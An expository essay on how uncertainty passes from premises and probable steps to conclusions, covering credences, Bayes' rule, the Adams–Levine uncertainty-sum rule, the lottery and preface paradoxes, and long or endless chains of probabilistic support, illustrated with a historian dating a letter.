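# How uncertainty passes through multi-step and circular arguments

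## Arguments, steps and degrees of belief

An argument consists of premises, a conclusion, and one or more steps from the premises to the conclusion. People are seldom certain of their premises, many steps are only probable, and long reasoning contains mistakes. How confident a person should then be in the conclusion is a question in both probability theory and epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge and justified belief. David Hume worried about a version of this problem in the eighteenth century, and philosophers and logicians have since formulated large parts of it mathematically.

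Logicians call an argument *valid* if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives this example: if it rains tomorrow, I will get wet; it will rain tomorrow; so I will get wet. This argument is valid, but anyone who doubts the forecast will usually doubt the conclusion too, and validity alone does not determine by how much.

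A small historical example shows most of the difficulties. A historian has an undated letter and claims that its author wrote it in 1794. Her reasons are that the paper dates from 1794 and that the author used paper in the year it was made. She is 95 percent sure of the first and 90 percent sure of the second. If both are true, the letter must be from 1794.

### Credence and uncertainty

A *credence* is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a person gives to a claim. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80 percent confident has a credence of 0.8. The *uncertainty* of a claim is one minus the credence or, as Adams and Levine defined it in 1975, the probability that the claim is false. The historian's uncertainty is therefore 0.05 about the paper and 0.1 about the habit. This meaning of *uncertainty* differs slightly from the everyday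 one, because a person who is sure that a claim is false has an uncertainty of 1 about it, even though she has no doubt.

People mostly say that they believe a thing or don't, but degrees of belief capture differences in confidence that the categories of belief, disbelief and suspended judgement miss. In *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, Titelbaum describes a physicist who believes that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source and also that her car will stop when she presses the brake. She bets her life on the brake every morning but would not bet it on fusion. If she then reads about new difficulties in reactor design, she may still believe in fusion, but less firmly.

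Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, adds an example with three sailors. The first is almost certain that there will be no storm, the second thinks this just more likely than not, and the third thinks it just less likely than not. If "belief" means "more likely than not", the first two believe that there will be no storm. But the second has far more in common with the third than with the first, who is almost certain and takes out his boat.

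People's degrees of belief are rarely as precise as 0.95. Edgington treats such numbers as an idealisation, like exact lengths in physics, and warns that an interesting result should not depend on small differences between them. In the letter example, a conclusion about the historian's reasoning would be of little use if it held at 0.95 but not at 0.93.

If exactly one of several possibilities must be true, a person's credences in them should sum to 1. Edgington defends this rule with the example of a three-horse race. Mary thinks each horse has a 0.5 chance of winning, so her credences sum to 1.5. She accepts a bet on each horse that pays her £12 if it wins and costs her £10 if it loses, which is reasonable at even chances. Whichever horse wins, she gains £12 once and loses £10 twice, leaving her £8 poorer.

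Critics of the argument object that someone who hates gambling may be very confident and still refuse every bet, and that avoiding a sure loss of money seems to be a practical reason for a rule about belief. Some philosophers therefore prefer a different defence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. They argue that for any credences that break the rules, there are others that come closer to the truth overall, however the facts turn out.

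### Conditional probability and independence

The probability of a claim *given* another is the share of the cases where the second holds in which the first holds as well. In symbols, for a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is above zero.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates conditional probability with American mortality figures. Of about 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000, about 2.4 million died during that year, so a randomly chosen American had a probability of about 0.009 of dying. Of the 16.6 million aged 75 or older, 1.36 million died, so the probability of death given that the person was at least 75 was 1.36 / 16.6, or 0.082. The probability that a person was at least 75, given that he or she died, was 1.36 / 2.4, or 0.57, so confusing the two gives an error of about a factor of seven.

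Two claims, E and H, are *independent* if learning that E is true does not change the probability of H: P(H | E) = P(H). The probability that both are true is P(E) multiplied by P(H | E), which equals the product of their separate probabilities, P(E) and P(H), only if the claims are independent.

In the letter example, the two reasons may not be independent. If paper was scarce in 1794, a writer who got a sheet that year probably used it at once, so learning the paper's date should raise the historian's confidence in the habit of using paper in the year it was made. She can avoid assuming independence by reading the 0.9 as a conditional probability, namely her credence that the writer used the sheet in the year it was made, given that the mill made it in 1794. The probability that both reasons hold is then 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855.

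### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule governs how a credence should change when evidence comes in. It is simplest in terms of *odds*, the probability of a claim divided by the probability that it is false. A horse with odds of 7 to 5 has a 7/12 chance of winning. The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio,

where the *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false: P(E | H) / P(E | not H).

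In the mortality figures, the odds of death are about 0.0088 before taking age into account. The fraction aged 75 or older was 0.57 among those who died and 0.056 among those who survived. The likelihood ratio is therefore roughly 10, so learning that someone is 75 or older raises the odds to about 0.089. This is a probability of 0.082, which matches the direct count. A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the credence, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged.

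Suppose a reader who knows nothing of the paper gives even odds that the letter was written in 1794, then reads a biography that dates it to that year. She judges that the biographer was four times as likely to print 1794 if that year is right as if it is wrong. Her odds rise to 4 to 1, and her credence to 0.8. The rule does not determine whether even odds were a sensible place to start. Philosophers disagree about this question, which they call the problem of the priors.

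Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* that the likelihood ratio also measures how strong an argument is. Suppose one person says that a book is in the library, and another denies it on the ground that the moon is made of cheese. On a chart of who supports and who attacks what, the denial appears as an attack, just as a good objection would. But it has no force, because the moon is equally likely to be made of cheese wherever the book is.

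### Arguments as graphs

Argument diagrams are useful for showing which claims depend on which. Each claim goes in a box, and an arrow runs from each reason to the claim it supports. Monroe Beardsley's 1950 textbook distinguished convergent and serial arguments, and Stephen Thomas added the term "linked" in 1977. Doubt about a reason affects the conclusion differently in each of these types.

*Linked* premises support a conclusion together, and a diagram can join them under a single arrow. Hitchcock (2014), in *The Linked-Convergent Distinction*, gives this example: the atmosphere of Mars is in a stable equilibrium; it would not be if there were life there; so there is no life on Mars. Neither premise supports the conclusion without the other. The historian's reasons are also linked. The sheet being made in 1794 shows only that nobody wrote on it earlier, and the writer's habit alone doesn't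 give a year.

In *convergent support*, several lines of support lead to one conclusion, each with its own arrow, and each counts without the others. Hitchcock's example is a case against the death penalty: it violates human rights codes, it cannot be reversed if a court has convicted an innocent person, it deters no better than a long prison term, and it is not needed to stop a murderer from killing again. A reader who rejects the claim about deterrence still has the other reasons. In the example of the letter, a biography that gives the date 1794 would add a second line of support to the one from the paper.

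In a *chain*, the conclusion of one argument becomes a reason in the next. The CNRS's *Convergent — Linked — Serial* calls this serial argumentation. The historian's claim about the paper probably rests on a chain: the watermark has a certain shape, so the sheet came from a certain mould, so the mill made it in 1794, so the letter dates from 1794.

Most real arguments mix these patterns, and sorting them takes judgement. *Argument Structure And Disciplinary Perspective* (1998) quotes Thomas's test for linked reasons, which is that each "needs the others to support the conclusion". Hitchcock points out that this test fails when an argument has a superfluous premise. Adding the false premise "Mars is an asteroid" to the argument about life on Mars leaves the argument as good as before. A critic who refutes one premise must therefore check that it was an *essential premise*, meaning that the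 conclusion does not follow from the other premises alone.

There is also a dispute about whether separate arguments for the same conclusion add up. Hitchcock reports that John Pollock doubted that they do and counted a conclusion as only as well supported as its strongest argument. Pollock treated the statements of two independent witnesses who agree as premises of one stronger argument. Support does accumulate under Marcin Selinger's formula, where two independent arguments that each give a claim a degree of acceptability of 3/4 together give it 7/8. Bayes' rule gives 9/10, starting from even odds, for two independent pieces of evidence that would each raise the credence to 3/4. These two figures differ little, and Pollock's treatment of witnesses also lets their agreement strengthen the support for a conclusion. Whether the lines of support really are independent matters much more than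 the choice among these methods.

### Three places where doubt can sit

A premise may be false. The mill may have made the paper in 1792, or the historian may have misjudged the writer's habits.

A step may make its conclusion likely without guaranteeing it, as when a thousand white swans make it likely that all swans are white. Doubt about a step and doubt about a premise are partly interchangeable. If the historian argues directly from "the mill made the paper in 1794" to "the letter dates from 1794", she has one premise and a step that holds with probability 0.9. If she adds the habit as a premise, the step becomes certain and the same 0.1 of doubt applies to the new premise instead.

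The reasoner may also have mistaken an invalid argument for a valid one. In an example from Edgington, someone thinks it 90 percent likely that Mary will get a higher mark than John in a test, and 80 percent likely that John will get a higher mark than Sue. To be consistent, he must think it at least 70 percent likely that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. Edgington's second example replaces the test with a tennis tournament in which everyone plays everyone. If he is 90 percent confident that Mary will beat John and 80 percent confident that John will beat Sue, he can consistently give any probability to Mary beating Sue, because Mary could beat John and John beat Sue while Sue beats Mary. A hurried reader may take the second argument for valid because it looks like the first.

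The historian could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose the mill was French and its ledger dates the paper to Year II of the revolutionary calendar, and she converts this to 1794. The ledger is right, but Year II began in September 1793, so the paper could date from 1793. She won't find this error by assessing her credence in the ledger, however carefully she does it.

Mistakes of this kind are hard to fit into the theory because its standard rules give probability 1 to every logical truth, including those that nobody has yet proved. A person who obeys the rules perfectly therefore never doubts a correct proof. Edgington acknowledges that two claims may be equivalent for reasons too obscure for anyone to have found, and that it seems harsh to call people irrational for missing them, but she sets the problem aside and keeps to elementary logic. Titelbaum similarly objects that requiring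 people's beliefs to be consistent would mean faulting them for contradictions they cannot see. Leaving out such mistakes hardly matters for a two-premise argument about a letter, but in a two-hundred-page proof they may be the largest source of doubt.

### A failed argument and a false conclusion

Suppose a critic proves that the mill made the sheet in 1792. The historian's argument fails, but the letter may still date from 1794 if the writer kept the sheet for two years. In that case, both of the historian's premises are false but her conclusion is true. Proof that the mill made the sheet in 1801 would refute the conclusion as well as the argument. If the critic shows only that the method of dating paper is worthless, he has not shown that the letter is from some other year, and the reader should return to whatever credence the remaining evidence supports.

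Probability theory keeps these cases apart with a rule that splits a credence by whether a premise is true:

P(conclusion) = P(premise) × P(conclusion | premise) + P(not premise) × P(conclusion | not premise).

Suppose that the historian would have a credence of 0.2 that the letter is from 1794 if she learned that the mill made the paper in some other year. Her credence in the conclusion should then be 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.865. The first product, 0.855, is the probability that both her reasons hold. The second, 0.01, is the probability that the argument fails but the letter is from 1794 anyway. It is small because she is confident in the premise. If her credence in the paper's date were only 0.5, the two products would be 0.45 and 0.1, and treating the probability that the argument works as the probability that the conclusion is true would give 0.45 instead of 0.55.

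Two discoveries would weaken the argument more than any change to these numbers. The paper expert might tell the historian that he took the year from this very letter, since everyone knows it is from 1794. She might also find the same date in three biographies, then learn that all three biographers copied it from one catalogue. Neither discovery would show that the date is wrong.

The letter raises several questions that a theory of uncertain argument has to answer. The theory must explain how doubt adds up across premises, steps and sources, and when having more of them makes a conclusion safer. It must also explain why reasoning in a circle, from the letter to the paper and back to the letter, does not help. Finally, it must address arguments written by machines, which can be too long for anyone to check and can draw many apparent confirmations from a single source.

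## How much uncertainty a conclusion inherits from its premises

In a valid argument, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and this limits how improbable the conclusion can be. Edgington gives the example of a student, John. According to a notice, either Dullard or Bright will give this week's logic lecture. Bright tells John that he isn't lecturing, so John infers that Dullard will. The notice could be wrong and Bright could be lying, but John is at least 99 percent sure of each premise, so he should be at least 98 percent sure that Dullard will lecture.

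### The sum of the uncertainties

The general rule is that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. Writing u for uncertainty, C for the conclusion and A₁ to Aₙ for the premises,

u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + u(A₂) + … + u(Aₙ).

The proof has two steps. First, because the argument is valid, C can be false only if at least one premise is false, so u(C) is at most the probability that at least one premise is false. Second, that probability is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties, because the sum counts every case with a false premise at least once, and counts it twice if two premises are false.

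Edgington pictures the second step with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8. However the matches lie lengthwise in the box, they overlap by at least 0.7. The box represents all the possibilities, and each match represents those in which one premise is true. The probability that both premises are true is therefore at least 0.7, which is 1 − (0.1 + 0.2).

The proof holds whether or not the premises are independent, but it assumes that the argument is valid. An inference that is only probable would add further doubt.

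### Ten premises at 0.95

Suppose an argument has ten premises and a person has a credence of 0.95 in each. Her uncertainties sum to 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, so her credence in the conclusion should be at least 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, state a partial converse of the rule: if every premise is essential, the conclusion's uncertainty can equal the sum of the premises' uncertainties, or 1 if that sum is greater than 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the condition that the premises are consistent with each other.

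The ten premises show why the converse holds. Since the first premise is essential, there is a possible situation in which the other nine are true and the conclusion is false. The argument is valid, so the first premise must be false in that situation. There is a similar situation for each of the other premises. We can give each of these ten situations a probability of 0.05, and give the remaining 0.5 to a situation in which all ten premises are true. Each premise is false in only one situation, so its credence is 0.95, as required. The conclusion is false in all ten of the situations where a premise is false, so its probability of being false is 0.5.

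This worst case is peculiar because no two premises are ever false together, so anyone who learned that one was false could be certain that the other nine were true. Adams and Levine note that the worst cases always involve some kind of extreme dependence among the premises, whereas people who list their premises usually have separate pieces of information in mind. If the premises are independent, the probability that all of them are true is the product of their probabilities, which here is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60.

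| Number of premises, each at 0.95 | Lowest possible probability that all are true | Probability that all are true if they are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.36 |

Dependence can also raise the probability that all ten premises are true. If one mistake would make several of them false at once, their failures overlap, and that probability can be as high as 0.95. So multiplying credences without knowing how the premises are related may give a figure that is too high or too low.

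### Why these figures are floors

The 0.60 is the probability that all ten premises are true, but the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. If the person would give the conclusion a credence of 0.5 on learning only that some premise was false, her credence in it should be 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.80. A critic who multiplies the ten credences and says the conclusion is only 60 percent likely ignores the cases where it is true despite a false premise. People can make the same mistake when they multiply the probabilities of a forecast's stages.

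The historian's uncertainties about her two premises, 0.05 and 0.1, sum to 0.15, so her credence that the letter dates from 1794 should be at least 0.85. If the premises are independent, the minimum is 0.855. The difference of 0.005 is the probability that both premises are false, which the sum counts twice. With two premises this probable, independence makes little difference to the minimum. Her actual credence of 0.865 was slightly above both minimums.

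Adding uncertain premises weakens the guarantee. Wallmann and Kleiter, in *Degradation in Probability Logic*, study how this widens the range of possible probabilities for the conclusion. In the example above, with ten premises at 0.95, the conclusion's probability can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. With twenty, it can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the premises place no limit on it even though each is very likely. Wallmann and Kleiter conclude that the rules of probability alone are a weak guide to decisions and need additional principles. Independence is one such principle, but it needs evidence.

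### Redundant premises

Many arguments from a large number of premises are much safer than the sum of the premises' uncertainties suggests, because the conclusion would survive the loss of some premises. Adams and Levine describe an argument that lacks this protection. In a telephone survey of 1,000 people, 629 report that they are Democrats. The pollster has 1,000 premises, one for each person's affiliation, and each is probable enough for her to accept by itself. Together they entail that exactly 629 are Democrats, but this conclusion is unsafe because a single false report makes it false unless another error cancels the first. Every premise is essential, so an uncertainty of only 0.001 in each is enough to reduce the conclusion's guaranteed minimum probability to zero.

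The conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats is much more reasonable. It follows from any 600 of the 629 reports, so no single report is essential. The conclusion could be false only if at least 30 of the reports were false.

Adams and Levine make this precise with the *minimal essential premise set*. A set of premises is essential if the conclusion no longer follows without it, and minimal if no smaller part of it is essential. If all the premises in such a set are false, the conclusion could be false too. For "exactly 629", each premise is such a set by itself. For "at least 600", the sets are all the possible selections of 30 Democrat reports.

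A survey of three people is small enough to work through. Suppose all three say that they are Democrats, each report has an uncertainty of 0.1, and the conclusion is that at least two of them are Democrats. The minimal essential sets are the three pairs of reports. Let p be the probability that the first and second reports are false together, q the probability for the first and third, and r the probability for the second and third. In looking for the worst case, one can ignore situations in which all three are false, because they use up more of the allowed uncertainty without making the conclusion any more false. The problem is then to make p + q + r as large as possible, subject to

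p + q ≤ 0.1, p + r ≤ 0.1, q + r ≤ 0.1,

where each inequality limits the uncertainty of one report. Adding the three gives 2(p + q + r) ≤ 0.3, so the conclusion's uncertainty is at most 0.15. It reaches this value when p, q and r are all 0.05. The simple sum would have given 0.3, and relying on only two of the reports would have given 0.2.

This is a *linear programme*, the task of maximising a sum when every constraint is also a sum with fixed weights. The same method works for any valid argument with consistent premises. It has one unknown for each minimal essential set and one constraint for each premise. A shortcut for larger arguments is to divide each premise's uncertainty by the size of the smallest essential set that contains it and add up the results. The total is always an upper limit on the conclusion's uncertainty, though the linear programme sometimes gives a tighter one.

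The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the shortcut to an argument with four premises, p, q, r and s, and the conclusion that p is true and at least one of q and r is true. The uncertainties are 1/11 for p, 2/11 each for q and r, and 4/11 for s. Adding them gives an upper limit of 9/11 on the conclusion's uncertainty. But s has a weight of zero because the conclusion does not depend on it, and q and r each have a weight of one half because only one of them is needed. These weights lower the limit to 3/11. Adding a doubtful premise therefore does not make a conclusion less secure if the conclusion follows without it.

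Adams and Levine suggest that people put the most effort into checking the premises with the largest weights. But they add that checking one premise may change the probabilities of the others. If the pollster calls one person back and finds that the interviewer misheard the answer, she should probably trust the interviewer's other reports less.

### What independence adds

Adams and Levine calculate that if 1,000 people each report being a Democrat, and each report has an uncertainty of 0.02, the conclusion "more than 900 are Democrats" has an uncertainty of at most 0.2. The uncertainty reaches this limit only if there is a 20 percent chance that exactly 100 reports are false and an 80 percent chance that none are. A faulty batch of interview forms might produce something like this. If the errors are independent, about 20 reports are likely to be false, and the chance of 100 or more is practically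 zero.

In the original survey, with an uncertainty of 0.02 in each report, the limit for "at least 600" is 629 × 0.02 / 30, or about 0.42. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty is less than 1 in 50,000. Most of people's confidence in such a conclusion therefore comes from an assumption about how errors occur, which cannot be derived from logic. In the small survey of three people, independence reduces the uncertainty from 0.15 to 0.028.

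Adams and Levine also consider someone who compares ten things in pairs and finds every pair identical. The historian might, for example, ask an expert to compare the handwriting of ten unsigned letters in all 45 pairs. The expert decides each time that the same person wrote both letters, and each judgement has an uncertainty of 0.1. Together, the judgements imply that one person wrote all ten letters. The smallest essential sets consist of the nine comparisons that involve a particular letter, so the conclusion's uncertainty can be as high as 45 × 0.1 / 9 = 0.5.

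This seems far too high for a conclusion supported by 45 judgements. Adams and Levine treat the judgements as reports with independent errors, and assume that every way of grouping the ten items was equally likely beforehand. Under these assumptions, the uncertainty of the conclusion is only about 0.02, even if the expert is right only two times in three. They call such inferences "deceptively deductive". The conclusion follows from the premises by logic alone, but a reader who finds it convincing is probably also relying on the independence of the errors. If the expert has mistaken a style of handwriting taught at one school for one person's handwriting, he could be wrong about many of the pairs for the same reason.

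Independence therefore matters differently in the two kinds of argument. When every premise is essential, the worst case is that no two premises fail together, but when the premises are redundant, the worst case is that they fail together in groups just large enough to make the conclusion false.

### The lottery paradox

So far the question has been how probable a conclusion is. People also want to know whether they may simply believe it, and a natural answer is that they may if it is probable enough. Henry Kyburg showed in 1961 that this answer leads to trouble. *A Review of the Lottery Paradox* (2007) presents his example as a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, in which a claim counts as very likely if its probability is above 0.99. The paradox runs as follows:

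1. It is rational to believe any claim that is very likely.
2. Ticket 1 has a probability of 0.999 of losing, so it is rational to believe that ticket 1 will lose. The same is true of ticket 2, and of every other ticket.
3. If it is rational to believe one claim and rational to believe another, it is rational to believe both together.
4. By repeated use of this rule, it is rational to believe that all 1,000 tickets will lose.
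5. It is also rational to believe that one ticket will win, since that is how the lottery works.
6. By the same rule again, it is rational to believe that every ticket will lose and that one will win, which is a contradiction.

Douven explains in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief* that the paradox comes from three principles that cannot all be right: the threshold for belief in line 1, the rule for combining beliefs in line 3, and the principle that it is never rational to believe an explicit contradiction.

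Each of the 1,000 premises has an uncertainty of 0.001. These add up to 1, so the sum rule doesn't guarantee the conclusion any probability above 0. The lottery reaches this worst case because only one ticket can win, so no two premises can be false together. If someone bought one ticket in each of 1,000 separate lotteries of this size, the probability that all of them would lose would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

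### The preface paradox

Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, found a problem similar to the lottery's in an ordinary situation with no guaranteed winner. He quotes the preface to a 1952 mathematics textbook in which R. L. Wilder thanks his colleagues and adds that the errors in the book are not their fault. Wilder assumes that the book contains errors, not just that it might.

Suppose a writer makes many assertions in a book and believes each of them. Readers found mistakes in her earlier books, including in statements she had been just as confident about. She therefore has good reason to believe that at least one assertion in the new book is false, and she says so in the preface. But if all the assertions in the rest of the book are true, the one in the preface is false. She knows that her beliefs cannot all be true, yet each of them seems rational.

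If the book contains 1,000 independent assertions and she has a credence of 0.995 in each, the probability that all of them are true is about 0.007, so she should be more than 99 percent confident that the book contains a mistake. The chance of a book without mistakes is higher if her mistakes tend to cluster, for example when one misread document leads to a page of false statements. Unlike in the lottery, where a winning ticket is guaranteed, nothing guarantees that the book contains a mistake, and her belief that it does rests on experience.

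Makinson tentatively answers that a set of beliefs can fail to be rational even though each belief in it is rational. The example shows only that each of the writer's beliefs is rational. He accepts the "perhaps unwelcome" consequence that she would have to change some of them to have a rational set. He doesn't say which ones, and it is hard to see which she should choose. She would be ignoring her record if she gave up the statement in the preface, and she has good evidence for every statement in the book.

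### Giving up the combination rule or the threshold

Kyburg kept the threshold and rejected the rule for combining beliefs. On his view, a person may believe of each ticket that it will lose without being entitled to believe that they all will, and the writer may believe every sentence in her book without believing the whole. As a result, a valid argument from several things a person believes does not always entitle her to believe its conclusion. Ordinary deduction is still useful, because the sum rule limits how uncertain the conclusion can be. Someone whose threshold for belief is 0.9 can safely combine ten premises that each have a probability of 0.99, however they depend on each other, but an eleventh could lower the conclusion's probability to 0.89.

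Edgington takes this as a reason to think in terms of degrees of belief. Combining two beliefs seems harmless because it usually adds only a little uncertainty, and degrees of belief can explain why a thousand combinations are not harmless. If belief is all or nothing, there is no obvious point at which the rule for combining beliefs should stop working.

Other philosophers keep the combination rule and give up the fixed threshold. The most direct way to do this is to require certainty for belief. A person who is certain of two claims can also be certain of both together, so neither paradox arises. But Edgington objects that people would then believe almost nothing, since they are certain of very little.

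A less drastic option is to let the standard for belief depend on the situation. Lin and Kelly (2012), in *A geo-logical solution to the lottery paradox, with applications to conditional logic*, prove a series of results against the requirement that what a person may accept should stay the same whichever question she asks. Someone who asks which of the 1,000 tickets will win has 1,000 equally likely answers and no reason to rule out any of them. If she asks only whether ticket 7 will win, she has two answers, one far more probable than the other. A rule sensitive to this difference could let her believe, when she asks the second question but not the first, that ticket 7 will lose.

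Someone who refuses to believe that any particular ticket will lose may still believe a newspaper report that she thinks is 99 percent likely to be correct. This is odd, because her ticket is even more likely to lose. The refusal is easier to defend for the lottery than for the preface, because the tickets are all alike and there is no reason to believe that one will lose rather than another. The writer of the preface has separate evidence for each of her assertions, and if she stopped believing them because the book is long, she would have to give up claims that she could reasonably have believed in a shorter one.

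## Chains of steps that are each only probable

In the lottery and the preface, the inferences are valid, so all the doubt comes from the premises. But the historian's chain runs from a watermark to a mould, a mill and finally a letter, and the steps themselves are only probable. If A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C. Probable support does not always carry over in this way, because A can make B more likely and B can make C more likely while A makes C less likely.

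Roche, in *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support*, gives the example of a card drawn at random from a standard pack. Learning that the card is a heart raises the probability that it is red from 1/2 to 1. Learning that it is red raises the probability that it is a diamond from 1/4 to 1/2. But learning that it is a heart lowers the probability that it is a diamond from 1/4 to 0.

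The same thing can happen when the second step is certain. Roche adapts an example from Dretske in which someone sees an animal that looks like a zebra. Suppose she began with a credence of 0.5 that the animal was a zebra, 0.01 that it was a cleverly disguised mule, and 0.49 that it was something that looks nothing like a zebra. What she sees rules out the third possibility, so her credence that it is a zebra rises to 0.5/0.51, or about 0.98. If it is a zebra, it is certainly not a disguised mule. Yet her credence that it is not a disguised mule falls from 0.99 to about 0.98.

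"Support" here means raising a probability, not necessarily making it high. Roche and Shogenji, in *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore*, distinguish four senses of confirmation. If B is highly probable given A, and B entails C, then C is also highly probable given A, so the observer should still be confident that she isn't looking at a mule. But she was already confident of that, and looking at the animal made her slightly less so.

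### When support carries over

Tomoji Shogenji proved in 2003 that support carries over if B *screens off* A from C, which means that once B is settled, A makes no further difference to C. As Roche writes it, the condition has two parts:

P(C | A and B) = P(C | B), and P(C | A and not B) = P(C | not B).

The card example fails the first part of the condition, because half of all red cards are diamonds but no heart is a diamond. The condition holds if a reliable witness looks at the card and says it is red, because his report bears on whether the card is a heart only through what it shows about the colour.

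Shogenji's proof compares the probability of C before and after learning A. Given screening off, the difference simplifies to

P(C | A) − P(C) = [P(C | B) − P(C | not B)] × [P(B | A) − P(B)].

The first bracket is positive because B supports C, and the second because A supports B, so A supports C. If the witness raises the probability of a red card from 0.5 to 0.9, the probability of a heart rises by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, from 0.25 to 0.45. The first bracket can't be greater than 1, so A never raises the probability of C by more than it raises the probability of B.

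Shogenji argues that testimony, memory and perception usually meet the screening-off condition, but he notes an exception. Suppose the Dalai Lama tells someone, in Hindi, that he lives in India. Living in India makes it more likely that he speaks Hindi, but someone who already knew where he lived would still learn from hearing him that he speaks it. Screening off fails here, even though his statement clearly supports the conclusion that he speaks Hindi.

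Roche's weaker condition covers such cases. It replaces the two equals signs with "at least as great as", so A may give C extra support beyond what comes through B, but may not count against C. In another of his examples, a reliable daughter reports that the neighbour's new car is a Ferrari. Even if she has the make wrong, the car is more likely to be a sports car than if she had said nothing. The proof needs only one more step, because extra support can only raise P(C | A) above its value under screening off. Roche also shows that his condition is sufficient for support to carry over, but not necessary.

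The historian can go wrong when an early clue supports the next step but also counts against a later claim for a separate reason. Suppose the watermark belongs to a cheap paper that merchants bought in bulk and kept for years. It may be excellent evidence that the mill made the sheet in 1794, and a sheet from 1794 is generally more likely than other sheets to carry a letter from that year. But people tended to use this kind of paper long after it was made, so the watermark could make it less likely that the letter dates from 1794.

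### How much credence is left after many steps

Even when support carries over, it gets weaker with each step. For a step from B to C, the rule that gave the historian her credence of 0.865 becomes the chain formula:

P(C) = P(C | B) × P(B) + P(C | not B) × P(not B).

In a longer chain, the result for one claim becomes the input for the next.

Suppose a ledger may or may not list a debt as paid. One clerk copies the ledger, a second clerk copies the first copy, and so on. Each clerk writes "paid" with probability 0.9 if the word is in the version in front of him, and with probability 0.2 if it isn't. If p is the probability that one version contains the word, the probability for the next copy is

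0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p.

If the original contains the word, the probabilities that the first five copies contain it are 0.9, 0.83, 0.781, 0.747 and 0.723. If it doesn't, they are 0.2, 0.34, 0.438, 0.507 and 0.555. The original makes less difference with each copy, because each copy multiplies the gap between the two series by 0.7 (0.9 − 0.2). After five copies the gap is 0.7⁵, or about 0.168.

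Both series approach 2/3, the only value that another copy leaves unchanged. It solves p = 0.2 + 0.7p, which gives p = 0.2/0.3.

| Number of copies | Probability of "paid" if the original has it | Probability of "paid" if the original lacks it | 0.9 multiplied by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
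| 20 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.12 |

The last column gives the product of the link strengths. For five links of 0.9, this is 0.59, the probability that all five copies contain the word if the original does. But the fifth copy can contain the word even if an earlier clerk left it out, because a later clerk may have put it back by mistake. The product leaves out these cases, which are the second term of the formula. It gives the right answer for the last claim only if no claim can be true when the one before it is false.

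The 2/3 is little help in working out what the original contained. Finding "paid" in the first copy has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, in favour of the original having it. The ratio falls to 1.3 for the fifth copy and 1.04 for the tenth, so finding the word in the tenth copy is almost no evidence that the original had it. The probability that the tenth copy contains the word is still high, but only because of the clerks' habits.

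These figures also assume screening off. Each clerk sees only the version in front of him, so the original affects his copy only through that version. If a clerk could also look at the original, the original could have much more influence on his copy.

### Chains with no first claim

If the first claim in a long chain hardly matters, a chain of reasons may not need one. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis and the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach argued about this for more than twenty years. Lewis held in 1929 that all knowledge of nature is only probable, but that a judgement of probability is worthless unless the reasons behind it eventually rest on something certain. Hume had already made a similar claim. Reichenbach disagreed, and described knowledge as "an elastic net of probability relations, floating in open space". Lewis replied that probabilities cannot support each other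 unless some of them can stand alone.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, trace Lewis's position to the mistake in the last column of the table. Lewis reasoned that a claim is probable only given some reason, which is itself probable only given another reason, and so on. He multiplied the probabilities along the chain and concluded that the product would shrink to zero if the chain never ended. No claim would then have any probability, so he thought the chain must end in a certainty. Bertrand Russell published the same argument independently in 1948. Reichenbach wrote to him the following March that he had left out the second term, and Russell admitted the error within weeks.

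At a symposium in December 1951, Lewis doubted that the correction would help and challenged Reichenbach to prove that an endless chain could lead to any value other than zero. Reichenbach died in 1953 without doing so.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg supplied the proof. Let α be the probability of a claim if the reason for it is true, and β its probability if the reason is false. If these two numbers are the same at every link, and neither is 0 or 1, an endless chain gives its conclusion a probability of

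β / (1 − α + β).

In their example, a bacterium has a certain trait with probability 0.99 if its mother had it and 0.02 if its mother didn't. The formula gives one bacterium, Barbara, a probability of 0.02/0.03, or 2/3, of having the trait, without any information about a first ancestor. The links are much stronger than the clerks', so an ancestor's influence fades more slowly, by a factor of 0.97 per generation. Whether an ancestor a hundred generations back had the trait still changes Barbara's probability by about 0.05. They reply that, although no real bacterium has infinitely many ancestors, the earliest ones are too remote to matter.

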